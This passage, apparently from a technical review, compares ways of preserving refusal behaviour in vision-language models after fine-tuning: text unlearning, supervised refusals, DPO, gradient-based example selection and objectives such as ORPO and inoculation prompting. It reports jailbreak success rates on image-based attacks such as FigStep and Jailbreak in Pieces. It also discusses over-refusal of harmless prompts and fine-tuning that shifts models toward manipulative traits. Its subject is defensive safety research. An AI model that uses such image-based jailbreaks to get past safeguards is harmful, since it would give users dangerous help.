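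−0.5 × ℓ(harmful answer) + ℓ(refusal) + KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of an answer to a harmful typed request. The first term makes harmful answers less likely and the second makes refusals more likely. The third keeps the new model π close to the original π₀ on ordinary questions.

Zong and colleagues instead used supervised training on text refusals, and Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of text answers. These are the attack success rates on tests with images, using the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 for the first and third methods:

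| Text-only training | Image test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusals (Zong and colleagues) | FigStep | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| Supervised refusals (Zong and colleagues) | VLGuard's harmful images | 72.6% | 56.6% |
| DPO (Lee and colleagues) | Average of three tests | 95.4% | 90.8% |
| Unlearning (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Jailbreak in Pieces | 75.7% | 7.5% |
| Unlearning (Chakraborty and colleagues) | miniJailBreakV | 37.5% | 1.8% |

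The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that supervised training ties refusals to particular prompts, whereas unlearning makes harmful text less likely after any prompt. If so, whether a request arrives as text or as an image should matter less after unlearning. DPO also makes harmful answers less likely, but its training signal fades once the model clearly prefers the better answer, while the first term of the unlearning loss keeps lowering the probability of harmful answers.

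The DPO result is also weak evidence against text-only training in general, since attack success on text fell only from 64.7% to 40.9%. The supervised training is stronger evidence, because it reduced attack success on plain typed requests to zero and still did little for images.

The unlearning study included no supervised training on refusals to the same text, so it can't show that unlearning was decisive. Its claim that safety data with images adds nothing is also too strong. Its unlearning run with images used only FigStep, a small set of requests written as text inside images. Supervised training on the more varied JailbreakV data reduced attack success on Jailbreak in Pieces to 7.9%, almost as low as text unlearning did.

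The tests also differ in how much of the harm is in the typed text. One prompt in the unlearning study is a question about how to plant the objects in the image on a plane without detection, which is alarming even without the picture, while FigStep's typed instruction is neutral. According to *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly harmful text is crucial for activating a model's internal signals of danger, so text-only training should look better on tests that put part of the harm into the typed words.

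But harmful words are not always enough. After the supervised text training, LLaVA still answered 85.1% of VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless pictures.

The largest gap in the evidence for unlearning is that the researchers did not test for over-refusal on harmless requests that look harmful. A model that had become far too cautious about such requests would also have scored well on the attacks. Accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs stayed at about 68%, which shows only that the model had not stopped answering in general.

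Training with images has given more consistent results. When Lee and colleagues used DPO with image examples from SPA-VL, attack success fell to 19.5% on text and 14.0% on images, although refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) tries to reduce such refusals by showing the model how a change of image can make the same typed request safe or unsafe, and reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal on three models. VLGuard needed only 2,000 images, so there is little reason to rely on text training alone for image inputs. For rarer kinds of input, where no safety data exists, text unlearning is worth trying if the developer tests the result on the new input.

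### Choosing the training examples

A developer can also try to reduce forgetting by leaving out the most damaging parts of the new data. Bach and colleagues do this without any safety examples. For each batch, their method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss and computes the length of the gradient for each of the others,

Gᵢ = ‖∇ℓᵢ(θ)‖.

It then trains only on the examples closest to the median, equal in number to a fifth of the batch.

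They tested this on four text tasks in succession, using adapters, and averaged attack success over the four stages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| EWC, all examples | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Penalty on KL divergence, all examples | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

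Random selection is an important control because training on less data also reduces forgetting. Selecting examples by gradient preserved much more refusal than random selection did, and average task performance was about as good as with all the examples, or better. Choosing the examples with the *smallest* gradients preserved even more refusal but lowered task performance by one or two points. The method requires 51% more computation.

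It is less clear that this would work for an extension, because selection would tend to remove short-answer tasks, which may be what the developer wants the model to learn. Image examples may also have large gradients simply because the input is unfamiliar. Selection also left attack success well above the levels that DER achieved in its own tests.

### Changing the training objective

Another option is to keep the data and change what training rewards. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives for training adapters on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Besides supervised training and DPO, they included *KL regularization*, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs:

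ordinary loss + λ × KL(π ‖ π₀).

*Odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO) adds a comparison between a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻ to supervised training:

−log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Another method, *inoculation prompting*, adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behavior with being asked for it.

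With up to 50,000 tokens of training data, all six training objectives left Llama-3.1-8B about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks, but differences appeared with more training. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, attack success rates were similar with ORPO (8.7%) and inoculation prompting (9.3%), but mathematical accuracy was higher with inoculation prompting (73.5%, compared with 60.0% for ORPO).

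The averages over all amounts of training are less impressive. On mathematics, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate, 6.8%, compared with 8.5% for supervised training. KL regularization had the highest, 11.5%, although the paper recommends it as one of the safer objectives. On the other three subjects, the six methods' confidence intervals overlap. ORPO and DPO also used unsafe answers marked as worse, so the methods differed in the safety information in their data as well as in their objectives.

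In the study, supervised training, DPO and inoculation prompting with 400,000 tokens or more made the model agree more often with statements typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic people. ORPO and KL regularization caused no measurable change. Inoculation prompting protected against jailbreaks but not against this change in character, and a test of refusal alone would not have shown the difference.

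All of these runs were short for an extension. The longest used 800,000 tokens, while LLaVA's second stage uses well over half a million examples, which is many times more data. If the choice of objective matters more with more training, it could matter a great deal when a developer adds a modality, but so far the evidence comes only from text and low-rank adapters.
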